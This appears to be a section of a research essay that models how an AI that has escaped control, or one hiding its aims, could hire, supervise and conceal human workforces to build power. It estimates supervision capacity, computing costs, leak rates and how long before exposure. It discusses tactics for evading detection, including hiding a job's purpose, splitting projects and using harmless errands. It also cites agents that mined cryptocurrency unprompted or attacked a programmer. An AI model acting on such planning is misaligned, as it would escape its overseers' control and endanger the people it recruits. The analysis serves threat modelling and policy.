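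An AI that conceals its purpose could use some of the same methods inside its owner's company, but secrecy would reduce output. Suppose it has a crew build a windowless room for computers but tells them the room is for storing furniture. The crew won't warn it that the ventilation is too weak for computers. Workers who know a job's purpose correct many of their manager's mistakes, as the café's baristas did.

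An escaped AI has no organization to improve and hires strangers for short periods, so the relevant evidence comes from the trials with beginners and the experience with simple errands. The table gives a range of d for each kind of work.

| Kind of work | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, simple tasks | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Skilled work by a trained person on commission | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
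| Skilled work by a beginner under the AI's direction | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| A whole organization, after several years with consent | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

A manager adds little to a simple task such as collecting a parcel, so it makes little difference whether the manager is an AI. The high value comes from the Alibaba warehouse, and the low value allows for wrong addresses and unclear requests. A trained electrician mostly directs himself, so the AI can lower his output mainly by asking for the wrong thing.

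The high value for beginners is ten times the low one because the evidence conflicts. The laboratory trial suggests about 0.1 for long, unfamiliar work with general-purpose models from 2025, while the surgical trials suggest about 1 for a narrow task with a purpose-built system. The best guess of 0.5 is for jobs between these two, using current models and a phone camera, and no trial has measured it. The low value for organizations is based on the shop and the café, where AI managers made expensive mistakes while managing only a few employees.

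These values affect which labor is worth buying. An hour of useful work from an American agency laborer costs about $41. If d is 0.5, the AI pays $82 for what the same laborer would produce in an hour under a competent manager, and if d is 0.1, it pays $410. A useful hour from an electrician costs about $100, or $111 if d is 0.9, and an electrician does electrical work much faster than a well-supervised beginner. So for skilled jobs it is usually cheaper, for now, to hire the tradesman, even before counting the attention the AI would give to supervising the beginner. Directing unskilled people makes more sense where skilled ones are scarce or refuse the job, or where the hourly wage is closer to $3 than $22.

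## How many workers could an AI supervise at once?

Human managers can supervise only a few people each. In Gallup surveys reported in Harter's *Span of Control*, the average American manager had 12.1 people reporting to them in 2025, up from 10.9 the year before. A minority with very large teams raise that average. The median is five or six people, about two-thirds of managers have fewer than ten, and 13% have 25 or more.

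Part of the reason is that nearly all managers have other work, which takes up 40% of the median manager's week. Harter recommends talking with each employee for 15 to 30 minutes every week, which takes only three to six hours for a team of 12. The rest of the job is planning, checking and sorting out problems, and the time this takes depends on the work. In 1951 the management scholar Ralph Davis suggested that senior managers could handle three to eight people, while supervisors of physical work on a factory floor could handle up to 30.

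### Why teams get harder to manage as they grow

In 1933 V. A. Graicunas, a Lithuanian-American management consultant, tried to explain the limit with arithmetic. A manager with n subordinates has n relationships with individuals. Each subordinate also deals with each of the others, which adds n(n − 1) relationships if the two directions count separately. Finally, the manager may deal with any subordinate in the company of any combination of the others, which adds n(2^(n−1) − 1). The total is

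n(2^(n−1) + n − 1)

For five subordinates, this gives 5 + 20 + 75 = 100 relationships. A sixth subordinate raises the total to 222, and twelve subordinates bring it to 24,708.

Managers with twelve subordinates cope without tracking 24,708 relationships because most of the possible combinations never matter. The formula is best read as an upper limit, and work gets closer to it as tasks depend more on each other. A manager of twelve couriers in twelve cities has only twelve relationships to look after, but twelve people building a house often get in each other's way, so their manager has many more.

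### One copy per worker

An AI can avoid much of this problem by running a separate copy of itself for each worker. Each copy then has one person to instruct and one job to remember, so adding a worker doesn't take attention away from the others.

Coordination brings back some of the difficulty. If an electrician can't start until the carpenters finish a wall, the copy directing the electrician has to know about the carpenters' progress. If a thousand copies all kept in touch with each other, they would have to maintain 499,500 connections. A hierarchy needs far fewer. With one coordinating copy for every ten below it, a thousand copies need 100 coordinators, then 10 above those, then 1 at the top, which adds about 11% more copies. But each coordinator works from summaries, and a summary may leave out a problem such as a crooked wall. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes,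 so a copy that checks another's plan may miss what a different person would have noticed.

Liu (2026), in *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?*, tested a similar arrangement on 200 software problems. A strong model with no access to the code managed a cheaper model. It told the cheaper model what to look at, wrote a plan from its reports, and reviewed the result. Together they solved 62% of the problems, compared with 51% for the cheaper model alone and 60% for the strong model alone. When the manager only reviewed finished work, the pair solved 53%, so most of the benefit came from instructions given before the work started. Liu also concludes that a weak manager makes a weak worker slightly worse, but that result is based on a difference of one problem out of 50.

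The manager in this test was in much the same position as an AI that relies on a worker's description of a building. But the worker was software, which follows instructions at once and never leaves early. In one early run, the manager wrote 317 tasks for a single problem, most of which a human crew would have ignored, and crashed the system.

Running more copies of an AI doesn't shorten the time it spends waiting for people to finish their work. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (2025) tested a manager built on GPT-5 that assigned work to people and AI agents. One version of the manager took an average of 46.9 hours per workflow, about 17 times as long as a version that chose its actions at random, because later tasks had to wait for people to finish earlier ones. Assigning all the tasks at the start reduced the waiting and achieved more of the goals in projects such as airline launches and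 marketing campaigns. A manager can rarely do this on a construction project, because nobody knows on the first day which deliveries will be late.

### What the computing costs

The most demanding form of supervision is watching a worker's camera feed continuously. AI models process text and images as small units called tokens. At one frame per second and about 260 tokens per frame, an hour of video is about 260 × 3,600 = 936,000 tokens, which costs $0.94 at $1 per million tokens.

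Actual prices range from below this figure to above it. Google's Gemini 3 models, released in late 2025, used about 70 tokens per frame at the normal setting and 280 at the high one, at a price of $0.50 to $2 per million tokens. An hour of video therefore cost between $0.13 and $2.02. As another check, the price of using leading models as programmers fell from about $6 to roughly $1 an hour in autumn 2026. Programming is different work, so this only suggests that close supervision costs a few dollars an hour at most.

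If the model gives an instruction every minute and reviews the last ten minutes of video each time, it reads every frame ten times, and the cost rises from $0.94 to $9.36 an hour. Companies that sell access to models usually charge much less for material that a model has just processed. If rereading a frame cost a tenth of the normal price, the total would be about $1.80 an hour.

Computing at $1.80 an hour adds about 5% to the cost of an American laborer hired through an agency at $33 an hour, and 45% to the cost of an errand runner hired at $4 an hour in a low-wage country. Computing therefore takes the largest share of the budget where labor is cheap, which is also where constant guidance was expected to be most useful.

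Token prices could also rise. In May 2026, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the supply of computing power to produce them, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

### An escaped AI's servers and a company's fleet

An escaped AI may find hardware harder to get than money. Watching 1,000 workers at once, at one 260-token frame per second each, means processing 260,000 tokens a second. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its servers, with eight Nvidia H800 chips, processed about 73,700 input tokens a second. More than half were repeats that the system had already stored, which leaves about 32,000 new tokens a second. The table uses this lower rate, counts each token once, and leaves out the computing needed to write instructions.

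| Kind of supervision | Tokens per worker per hour | Cost at $1 per million tokens | Workers per eight-chip server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant video, 260 tokens per frame | 936,000 | $0.94 | 120 |
| Constant video, 70 tokens per frame | 252,000 | $0.25 | 460 |
| One 260-token frame every ten seconds | 93,600 | $0.09 | 1,200 |
| A few photos and messages per hour | 20,000 | $0.02 | 5,800 |

These numbers are rough because DeepSeek's model handled text and newer chips are faster. Some of the best models may also be too large to run on a single server. At $2 per chip per hour, renting the server costs about $140,000 a year, which an escaped AI would have to pay before any wages.

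A full-time worker is on duty for 2,000 of the year's 8,760 hours. If workers are spread evenly across time zones, a server that can watch 120 people at once can supervise about 500 full-time workers. The crew on a single building site all work the same shift, so there the server can supervise only 120.

Companies can run far larger fleets. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Together they made more than a billion decisions that month. If 30,000 agents ran throughout the month, each made about one decision every 80 seconds, a plausible pace for instructing a person through an earpiece. With one worker per agent, a fleet of that size could guide 30,000 people at once.

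Anthropic also has to monitor the agents. Software screens every action before it happens, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, and about 50 of those reach a human. A few people can oversee this much work when it happens on a computer and leaves a complete record, but a plumber's work doesn't leave one.

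### Companies that manage by software

Delivery and ride companies already supervise millions of physical workers through apps. The app offers the job, sets the price, gives the route and tracks the worker's phone. The customer then confirms the result, often without meaning to, by getting out of the car or eating the food.

At the end of 2024, Uber had about 31,100 employees and roughly 8.2 million drivers and couriers, or about 260 per employee. But many of those drivers and couriers work only a few hours a week. If each trip takes half an hour, Uber's 3.07 billion trips in the fourth quarter add up to about 3.1 million full-time jobs, or 100 per employee. On the same assumption, DoorDash's 685 million orders that quarter add up to only 29 full-time jobs for each of its roughly 23,700 employees.

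These ratios don't measure how many workers each manager supervises. Many of the employees write software, sell advertising or, at DoorDash, deal with restaurants, and have no contact with drivers. But the headcount also leaves out people at outside firms who handle part of the customer support. The companies don't publish how many of their employees deal with accidents, complaints and suspected fraud. Even so, an operation with 100 full-time workers per employee of any kind is far leaner than one with a manager for every dozen workers.

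Warehouses also use software to discipline workers. In 2018 a lawyer for Amazon described a system that tracked each worker's speed and generated warnings and dismissals for low productivity without a supervisor's input, although supervisors could override it. Amazon had dismissed about 300 people for low productivity at one Baltimore warehouse in a little over a year. Luna, the shop agent that did nothing about 17 late arrivals, could have handled them with a much simpler system.

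Companies now commonly use software for some management tasks. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys that put adoption at 90% in the United States and 79% in Europe. These figures count any tool that partly automates a manager's task, so they include many companies where a human still makes the decisions. The review also reports harder work, more surveillance and less job satisfaction.

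The European Union's Platform Work Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 2026, requires a person to make any decision to suspend or close a platform worker's account. An authorized AI that managed couriers in the EU would need people to make these decisions, and it would need more of them as its workforce grew.

### Experiments that compared AI and human managers

Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024), in *Toward human-centered AI management*, hired 504 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to fill in a 100-question personality questionnaire. Some were told that an algorithm would judge whether they had taken it seriously, and others that a researcher would. A $1.30 bonus depended on the judgment. In the algorithm group 63.9% took it seriously, compared with 64.3% in the researcher group, and the groups did not differ significantly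 in motivation, sense of fairness or willingness to do similar work again.

This experiment is weaker evidence about AI management than it seems, because the "manager" was a short script that applied three fixed rules to the answers. The researcher applied the same rules, and neither gave instructions or helped anyone. The experiment shows that people worked as hard for a judge they believed to be a machine as for a human one, at least for fifteen minutes. In a survey by the same researchers, 66% of 488 people in the UK disapproved of replacing human managers with AI, so what people say about AI bosses is a poor guide to how they behave under one.

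In a longer experiment, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) paid 382 people to play the video game Minecraft (*Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*). The players had three ten-minute rounds to make an iron pickaxe, and a manager rated them and set their pay after each round. Human managers paid 29 cents a round on average. An AI that used rules written by people paid 18 cents, and the players stayed just as motivated and felt just as fairly treated. A different AI, trained on other people's ratings of game videos, paid 11 cents, and motivation fell.

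This probably wouldn't let an AI get labor for less in real jobs if it had to recruit strangers. The players had already joined, couldn't compare their pay with one another, and worked for only about 40 minutes. Real workers who earn 40% less than they could elsewhere tend to leave.

A study that the AI manager's seller helped run compared AI and human coaching among 26 remote employees of a marketing agency. The BBC's *Would having an AI boss be better than your current human one?* reports that employees coached by the AI planned their day in advance 44% of the time and logged in on time 42% of the time, compared with 45% and 44% for those coached by a human. For employees coached by both, the figures were 72% and 46%. With about nine people in each group, even the large difference in planning could be partly due to chance.

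Workers may be less productive if they know that their boss is an AI. *Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*, a 2021 field experiment, found that feedback written by AI made employees more productive, but that telling them it came from an AI offset the gain. Disclosure did less harm among employees who had been at the company longer. An AI that directs strangers has no long-serving employees, so it would either lose some output by disclosing that it is an AI or have to hide it.

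None of these experiments had an AI manage people who lift, cut or install things. Together with the Alibaba warehouse trial, they suggest that workers' dislike of an AI boss won't be what limits S.

### Checking the work

An AI can instruct many workers at once by running copies of itself, but it still has to check whether they did the job. Photographs don't show hidden work, such as the surface under a coat of paint, and image generators have made them easy to fake. This is presumably one reason so many RentAHuman listings ask for several kinds of proof.

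AI models don't judge the evidence reliably either. The automated judge for the Remote Labor Index accepted almost three times as much of one model's work as human experts did. In the Minecraft experiment, human managers rated 46% of the players as advanced, while each AI manager gave that rating to 1%. If the human managers were right, the AI managers were too strict. A manager that makes these errors pays for bad work or loses good workers.

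The AI can pay a second person to check the work. If a check costs as much as the job, checking every job doubles the bill, while checking one in five adds 20%. Spot checks also discourage cheating, but only if the worker has enough to lose. Suppose the worker values the effort of doing a job properly at almost the whole payment. With one job in five checked, someone who fakes the work still gets paid four times out of five, so cheating is worthwhile unless getting caught loses them more than four jobs' pay on top of the payment for the faked job. A courier who does twenty errands a week and gets paid on Friday could lose that much, but an escaped AI would mostly hire people for single errands, and they wouldn't have that much to lose.

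Disputes are another difficulty. A worker says he waited twenty minutes at the address, and the person who was supposed to meet him says nobody came. Both may be honest if the address was wrong. If 1,000 workers did eight jobs a day and one job in twenty led to a dispute, there would be 400 disputes every working day. Copies of an AI could easily read them all, but they would still lack the evidence to settle them. If the AI always pays, it will attract false claims, and if it often refuses, it will soon have trouble hiring.

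Some mistakes on site need immediate physical work. If a worker drills through a water pipe, someone has to close the valve, move the furniture and find a plumber, and the AI can do only the last of these. On a normal building site a foreman would deal with it, and would probably have known where the pipe was. A worker alone in the building has to close the valve and move the furniture while holding a phone. More computing doesn't help, because the worker needs another person there.

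### When supervision sets the limit

These estimates give S for different ways of working. The numbers for a single site are guesses, because no one has tested an AI that coordinates more than a few physical workers in one place. They start from the 10 to 30 people a human supervisor can handle and are raised somewhat because the AI could assign a copy of itself to each worker.

| Arrangement | Escaped AI with one eight-chip server | AI with a fleet of 30,000 agents |
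|---|---|---|
| Separate errands, checked by photo | About 5,000 | Millions |
| Constant guidance by video, separate jobs | About 100 | 30,000 |
| One site with no human foreman | 10 to 50 | 10 to 100 |

An escaped AI with $1 million a year can pay about 10 workers at $25 an hour or 67 at $3. Its budget therefore limits the number of workers more than its capacity to supervise them does, unless it puts all the cheaper workers on one site. With $100 million, it could pay 1,000 to 6,700 people. One server could manage all or nearly all of them on simple errands, but watching them all at once by video would take about 8 to 55 servers.

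On a single site, supervision becomes the limit at a few dozen workers, however much computing the AI has. The usual solution is to hire foremen. With one foreman for every 15 laborers, each paid twice a laborer's wage, the wage bill rises by about 13%, and an AI with 1,000 workers has 67 foremen to deal with. Contractors include the cost of foremen in their price. An authorized AI can hire them openly, so supervision would rarely hold it back for long. With $10 billion a year, it could pay for 100,000 workers at $25 an hour, and even 30,000 agents would be enough to supervise them if most of the workers had human foremen.

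A foreman has to understand what the crew is building, though, so an AI that is hiding its project can use foremen only if the work looks ordinary to them. If it has to split the project so that nobody on site sees the whole, it must do the foremen's job itself, and then it can direct only a few dozen people in one place, even with a large company's budget.

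## How long could an AI keep hiring before it was exposed and stopped?

An AI that has escaped or is hiding may lose its workforce long before it runs out of money, because anyone it hires might expose it.

### Expected labor before exposure

Suppose each full-time worker exposes the operation at a constant rate of h per year, independently of the others. With N workers the combined rate is hN, so exposure comes after 1/(hN) years on average. Until then the AI gets N worker-years of labor each year, and the expected total is

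N × 1/(hN) = 1/h

worker-years. The number of workers cancels out. If h is 1/100, the AI can expect 100 worker-years before exposure, whether it employs 10 people for ten years or 1,000 people for about five weeks. Hiring more people gets the work done sooner but doesn't get more of it done.

Individual operations would vary widely around this average. With h at 1/100, one in ten would end before about 11 worker-years, half would end before 69, and one in ten would last past 230.

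Exposure doesn't stop the work at once, because somebody has to believe the report, find out who is behind the hiring and act. If that takes D years and the workers carry on in the meantime, the total becomes

1/h + N × D

With 1,000 workers, a delay of three months adds 250 worker-years, for a total of 350. With 10 workers, it adds 2.5. The two terms are equal when N is 1/(hD), which is 400 workers in this example. With more workers than that, the speed of the response affects the total more than the workers' discretion does.

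The AI may also finish its project before anyone exposes it. If the project lasts a fixed time T, the first term becomes (1 − e^(−hNT))/h. Ten workers employed for five years would then be expected to produce 39 worker-years, compared with 50 if exposure were impossible. The delay adds labor only if exposure happens.

Because h is the risk per person, not per hour, part-time work lowers the total labor the AI can expect. If each worker does ten hours a week and is as likely to expose the operation as a full-time employee, that total falls from 100 worker-years to 25. For single errands, the risk is easier to count per job. If one errand in 10,000 led to discovery and each took an hour, the AI would get 10,000 hours of labor on average, or five worker-years.

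An AI can also be exposed for reasons unrelated to its workers, for example when a hosting company notices the AI on its servers. If such exposures occur at a rate of c per year, expected labor before exposure is N/(c + hN). With c at 1/2 and h at 1/100, 10 workers provide about 17 worker-years and 1,000 provide about 95. A small operation therefore gets well under 1/h, which is 100 worker-years here.

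The formula also assumes that workers notice things independently, but fifty people on one building site all see the same building. If the first dozen find nothing odd about it, the rest probably won't either, so the risk of exposure from the site is less than fifty times the risk from one worker. But workers who discuss what they've seen may become more certain that something is wrong. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

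### Leak rates from known scandals

To test popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings, Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated how often people who share a secret give it away. He assumed that a single leak by any insider ends the conspiracy, and he left out discovery by outsiders. The chance of exposure within t years is then

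L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

and p is the chance that one person leaks in a year. It corresponds to h for leaks by insiders alone. Grimes estimated p from three scandals, assuming that each had at least an even chance of exposure by the time it came out.

| Scandal | People counted | Years until exposure | Worker-years per exposure (1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance program | 30,000 | 6 | 245,000 |
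| The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men's syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 238,000 |
| Unsound forensic work at the FBI's laboratory | 500 | 6 | 4,100 |

Grimes's results also show that the total labor a group can use before it is likely to be exposed is about the same however many workers it has. Using the lowest leak rate, he calculated that a group could keep its chance of exposure below 5% for five years with up to 2,531 people, for ten years with 1,257, or for fifty years with 251. Each of these is about 12,500 worker-years.

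The rule breaks down for very large groups. Because φ cannot exceed 1, the rule implies that even a conspiracy of millions would take a year on average to be exposed, and no evidence supports such a minimum. For the 411,000 people that Grimes assigned to a faked moon landing, his formula gives 3.7 years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. Without the cap on φ, it would give about 1.8 years.

nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, pointed out another mistake. For shrinking groups, the calculated chance that exposure had already happened fell over time, which is impossible. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, fixed this by adding up the risk over time, which left the results for groups of constant size unchanged. The correction is useful here because an AI's workforce would probably grow. If the risk adds up with each worker-year, expected labor before exposure is still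 1/h, however the workforce changes. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, applied the model to growing groups but reused the old leak rate, so that paper provides no new evidence about h.

The leak rates themselves are a bigger problem. In the same discussion, Martin Robbins objected that nobody can get a general value from three numbers when one is more than 50 times as large as either of the others. In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), the philosopher Kurtis Hagen argues that Grimes sampled only conspiracies that were exposed, which makes leaks look more common than they are. He also argues, following the philosopher M Dentith, that Grimes made leaks look rarer by counting the staff of whole institutions, although most of them knew nothing. If only 300 of the agency's 30,000 employees had known about PRISM, the leak rate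 would be a hundred times higher, or one exposure per 2,400 worker-years. Hagen would also date the Tuskegee deception from 1932, which lengthens it to 40 years and lowers its leak rate by about 40%.

Hagen's most relevant point for a hidden employer is that leaks often change nothing. An AT&T technician described the National Security Agency's surveillance in 2006, and two of the agency's employees also spoke up, years before Edward Snowden produced documents in 2013. Peter Buxtun tried repeatedly to expose the Tuskegee study before he succeeded. So h is the rate at which people talk, multiplied by the share of reports that somebody believes and acts on.

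Even with better data, these scandals would be only a rough guide to an AI's workforce. A government employee risks a career by talking, while a courier might lose one client, but the courier knows much less.

### Secrecy in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, employed about 125,000 people at its peak but kept its purpose from the public until August 1945. Most of the workers didn't know what they were making. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, young women adjusted the dials on machines that separated uranium, and learned what the work was for only after the bombing of Hiroshima.

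From September 1943 to the end of the war, the Army's counterintelligence officers still handled more than 1,500 cases in which secret information reached people who weren't supposed to have it. If the workforce averaged about 100,000 over those two years, that is one known leak per 130 worker-years, a far higher rate than any of Grimes's. In March 1944 a Cleveland newspaper ran an article about a secret city in New Mexico that named J. Robert Oppenheimer as the man in charge.

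None of these leaks revealed the bomb to the public. The government had asked editors not to print anything about atomic energy, and the wartime public had little wish to pry. The Soviet Union looked harder and learned more. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and concluded that they were working on a weapon. At least three people at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, later passed details to the Soviets. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, did not confess until January 1950.

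An escaped AI would have no censor or patriotic press to protect it, so more of its leaks would probably lead to its exposure. The project had one leak per 130 worker-years among screened employees in wartime, which suggests that one per 100 worker-years is a reasonable rate for hired strangers.

### People recruited online for sabotage in Europe

Russia's recruitment of saboteurs in Europe is the nearest modern case of a hidden employer that pays strangers. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), which updates a count kept with the think tank GLOBSEC, lists 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026. Of the 172 people identified as taking part, about 95% had no formal connection with Russian intelligence. Poland's security service opened 69 espionage investigations in 2024 and 2025, as many as in the previous three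 decades, and 62 people were under arrest, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Poland warns Russia is moving from low-cost recruits to professional sabotage cells* (2026). The Polish figures cover all espionage, not only jobs given to people recruited online.

These counts are hard to turn into a value for h because they contain little information about people who were never caught. European security services say they have prevented more attacks than have succeeded, according to Novinite's *Wagner Operatives Recruited to Carry Out Sabotage Across Europe*. If so, a crew could expect to complete less than one job before the police stopped it. But ICCT also reports that Germany recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 and rarely identified anyone responsible. ICCT's own list has only 15 incidents for Germany in four years. Some of the 320 may have been accidents or ordinary vandalism,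 and security services have reason to overstate how many attacks they prevented.

The European cases also show how one exposure leads to others. About 90% of the people on ICCT's list acted with at least one other person. After a group of British nationals were exposed as recruits of the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organization, agencies gradually mapped a wider network, according to European Pravda's *Media* (2026). The sabotage still continued, because arrests in Warsaw or London don't reach an employer in Moscow. The Polish service says Russia now relies less on one-time recruits found online.

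The formula assumes that any exposure ends the operation, which is true only if investigators can trace the employer through the worker. An escaped AI might keep operating after a courier's arrest until someone traced it to its servers.

All of these recruits did things that police investigate, such as arson and vandalism. Carrying a parcel across town does no damage and prompts no investigation, so h could be hundreds of times lower for ordinary errands.

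### Screening jobs for signs of abuse

Marketplaces could look for suspicious jobs before anyone does them. In their study of RentAHuman, Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules that checked each job's wording, price and size for warning signs. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 listings, 51 of which the researchers had judged to be abusive.

That result is probably too good. Mehta and Deshkumar tested the rules on the same listings they had already read, which is easier than judging new ones. They had also been unsure about two of the flagged listings until the rules picked them out, and if they had decided the other way, there would have been three false positives. The six kinds of abuse in their table add up to only 35 listings, which leaves 16 of the 51 unexplained. The researchers call the rules a minimum baseline and warn that careful posters would be harder to catch.

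If a large platform wrongly flagged one in roughly 250 harmless listings, it would have many to review. DoorDash handles almost a billion orders a quarter, so at that rate about 4 million of them would need a second look.

The rules' main weakness against a hidden project is that they are designed to catch jobs that are bad in themselves, so a lawful, harmless errand passes no matter who ordered it. To find a harmful project made of such errands, somebody would have to compare many jobs, and the platforms, banks and suppliers involved each see only some of them.

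### Workers who don't know what their task is for

A worker who doesn't know the purpose of a job can't reveal it. Mehta and Deshkumar note that RentAHuman listings show workers the immediate instructions but not the goal behind them. Some of the saboteurs in Europe did not know they were working for Moscow, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

Such workers also have no reason to keep quiet. Someone paid to photograph a warehouse may mention it to friends or post the picture, and will answer a detective's questions. But these accounts expose the AI only if they reach someone who understands their significance. The workers who guessed that they were dealing with an AI, on TaskRabbit and in Andon Labs' gym, kept working. As more companies let software hire people, a strange employer will seem even less worth reporting.

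The law generally protects people who don't know that they are part of a crime. English law calls such a person an "innocent agent" and holds whoever set them to work guilty, as if that person had done the act. Krook gives the example of a man named Saunders, who handed his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. Saunders was convicted of murdering the child, and his wife was not convicted.

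Workers are protected only if they really don't know about the crime. Krook writes that a worker who suspects a crime and decides not to ask questions may count as having intended it. Since the law doesn't treat an AI as a person, no one may be criminally liable if the workers knew nothing and the human user never meant any harm. To close this gap, Krook proposes strict liability, which doesn't require proof of intent, for users and hired workers where the risk is common knowledge.

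These rules could affect h in opposite ways. Under present law, a worker who discovers the truth has good reason to stop and tell the police, because continuing would end the protection. But one with a vague suspicion may prefer not to find out more. Strict liability would give people a reason to check a client before accepting a job, which would make hiring harder for an escaped AI. It could also discourage reports, because a worker who discovered the truth after accepting the job would be admitting to an offense by reporting it.

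### How quickly would anyone act?

The delay, D, is shortest when the AI runs on its developer's own servers. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that used its Claude model against about thirty organizations. Over about ten days, the company banned accounts as it worked out the extent of the campaign. People directed the hacking, but a developer could cut off a misbehaving agent the same way.

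In two incidents Krook mentions, AI agents acted without being told to. An agent that Alibaba was training began mining cryptocurrency. A firewall detected the activity, and the engineers at first treated it as an ordinary security problem. In February 2026, a programmer who had rejected an agent's code found that it had published an article attacking him. He saw the article quickly because it was public and about him, but it didn't show who was running the agent. In both incidents, somebody noticed the effects before anyone understood the cause, but neither gives a number for D.

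Investigations across borders take much longer. ICCT added 41 incidents in its latest update, of which 29 happened before the second half of 2025, including 20 in 2024. ICCT explains that many cases become public only when investigations end or new evidence appears, so agencies may have known about some earlier. In RUSI's *Russia’s ‘disposable’ saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026), Kinga Redlowska, an expert on illicit finance, says that Europe was slow to recognize the incidents as one campaign and that money moves faster than legal cooperation between countries.

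Courts take longer still, but D doesn't have to include that time, because an arrest or a frozen account stops the work long before a verdict. *Les opérations « hybrides » russes en Europe* (Gloaguen, 2026) lists seven men charged with stenciling political graffiti in Paris in June 2024, whose trial began in February 2026.

For an escaped AI that hires across several countries, a middle guess for D, the time before it is exposed and stopped, is three months. It could be ten days if one company controls the servers, or a year if nobody sees how the cases are connected.

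### The three cases compared

The table applies these estimates to operations planned to last three years. For the escaped AI, it uses an h of 1/100, which is close to the Manhattan Project's leak rate. Outside checks and disloyal strangers would raise h, and ignorance and disbelief would lower it. For the concealing AI, the table uses an h ten times lower, because its workers see an ordinary employer. The concealing AI's D is one month, because its owner can cut off its access in a day but may need time to believe the evidence. All of these values are guesses.

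| Case | h | D | Worker-years from 10 workers | Worker-years from 1,000 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escaped AI | 1/100 | 3 months | 27 | 350 |
| Concealing AI | 1/1,000 | 1 month | 30 | 1,030 |
| Authorized AI | None | None | 30 | 3,000 |

The worker-years are paid time. At a yield of 0.4, the escaped AI's 350 would produce about 140 useful ones.

With 10 workers the three cases hardly differ, since each operation would probably last the full three years. The escaped AI's 27 worker-years leave out the risk that someone finds its servers. If that happened at a rate of 1/2 per year, the total would fall to about 16. With 1,000 workers the escaped AI gets about an eighth of the labor an authorized one does, most of it during the delay between exposure and shutdown. If h were ten times higher, its total would fall only from 350 worker-years to 260. If investigators acted within ten days,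 it would fall to about 130. Faster cooperation between banks, platforms and police would therefore limit a large hidden workforce more than getting workers to report sooner.

An AI that tries to avoid detection while employing 1,000 workers could expect a year before exposure. That estimate depends heavily on whether its owner orders an audit, which an owner who is pleased with the visible results may not do.

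Neither h nor D applies to an authorized AI. If its aims are hostile, workers can't report those aims because their instructions wouldn't reveal them.

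## How much labor would decisive power take?

Keeping decisive power may take more labor than winning it. Nobody has ever had such power over the whole world, so there is no direct record of how much labor it takes. The best available comparisons are the largest projects people have built quickly and the workforces that keep a modern country running.

### What large projects took

The Manhattan Project is the usual comparison because it was huge, secret and gave one country a weapon no other country had. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) reports that the project's workforce grew from almost nothing in late 1942 to 125,310 people 22 months later. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* compares the project's plant, payroll and labor force with those of the whole American car industry.

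The project had to hire far more people than it employed at its peak. On the two largest construction sites, 17% to 20% of the workers left every month, and Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on the project by August 1945. If 17% leave each month, the average worker stays about six months, so 485,000 people would supply around 240,000 worker-years. Some of that time fell after the war, so 200,000 is a fair round figure. The project hired more than two people for every worker-year of labor, and a hidden employer with the same turnover would have more than two people who could expose it for every worker-year.

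Apollo was several times larger. Historical tables from NASA (2023) put the agency's staff and contractors at 75,000 people in mid-1961, 411,000 in 1965 and 246,200 in 1968. The yearly figures from 1961 to 1968 add up to 2.2 million worker-years, of which roughly two-thirds, or 1.5 million, went to human spaceflight. NASA's table shows contractor employees across all its programs rising from 36,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965, but American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* describes this as growth in the Apollo workforce. Apollo cost $25.8 billion, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* Much of the work was engineering done at desks, which an AI could do itself. If desk work made up half of the 1.5 million worker-years, about 750,000 worker-years of physical work would remain.

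The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, and its first plant in Arizona is a good modern example. Construction started in April 2021, according to Zafar, in *TSMC Can Create Up To 12,000 Jobs In US*. Taipei Times (2023) reported 12,000 workers on the site in August 2023, some of whom may have been working on a second plant. Axios' *TSMC is booming in Phoenix* (2025) says production began in 2024 with 3,000 employees, while Zafar expected production to begin in the first half of 2025. If the crew averaged half its peak of 12,000 over three and a half years, the plant took about 21,000 worker-years to build.

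Labor was a small part of the cost. CHIPS for America's *TSMC Arizona Community Impact Report* (2024) gives a total of more than $65 billion for three plants, or about $22 billion each. At a contractor's rate of $90 an hour, 21,000 worker-years would cost about $3.8 billion, roughly a sixth of the cost of one plant. Most of the rest pays for machines that only a few companies can make. TSMC also sent specialists from Taiwan to help with construction and install equipment. An AI that could hire 12,000 builders would still need the machines and the specialists.

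Data centers need fewer people. When Meta announced a $10 billion data center in Louisiana in December 2024, it expected 5,000 construction workers at the peak and about 500 permanent jobs. If the average crew is again half the peak and construction takes six years, that is 15,000 worker-years.

The table compares these projects with some permanent workforces. The British Army represents a mid-sized army, the electricity figure is based on US government employment statistics, and the chip figure is an estimate for 2021 by the consulting firm Deloitte.

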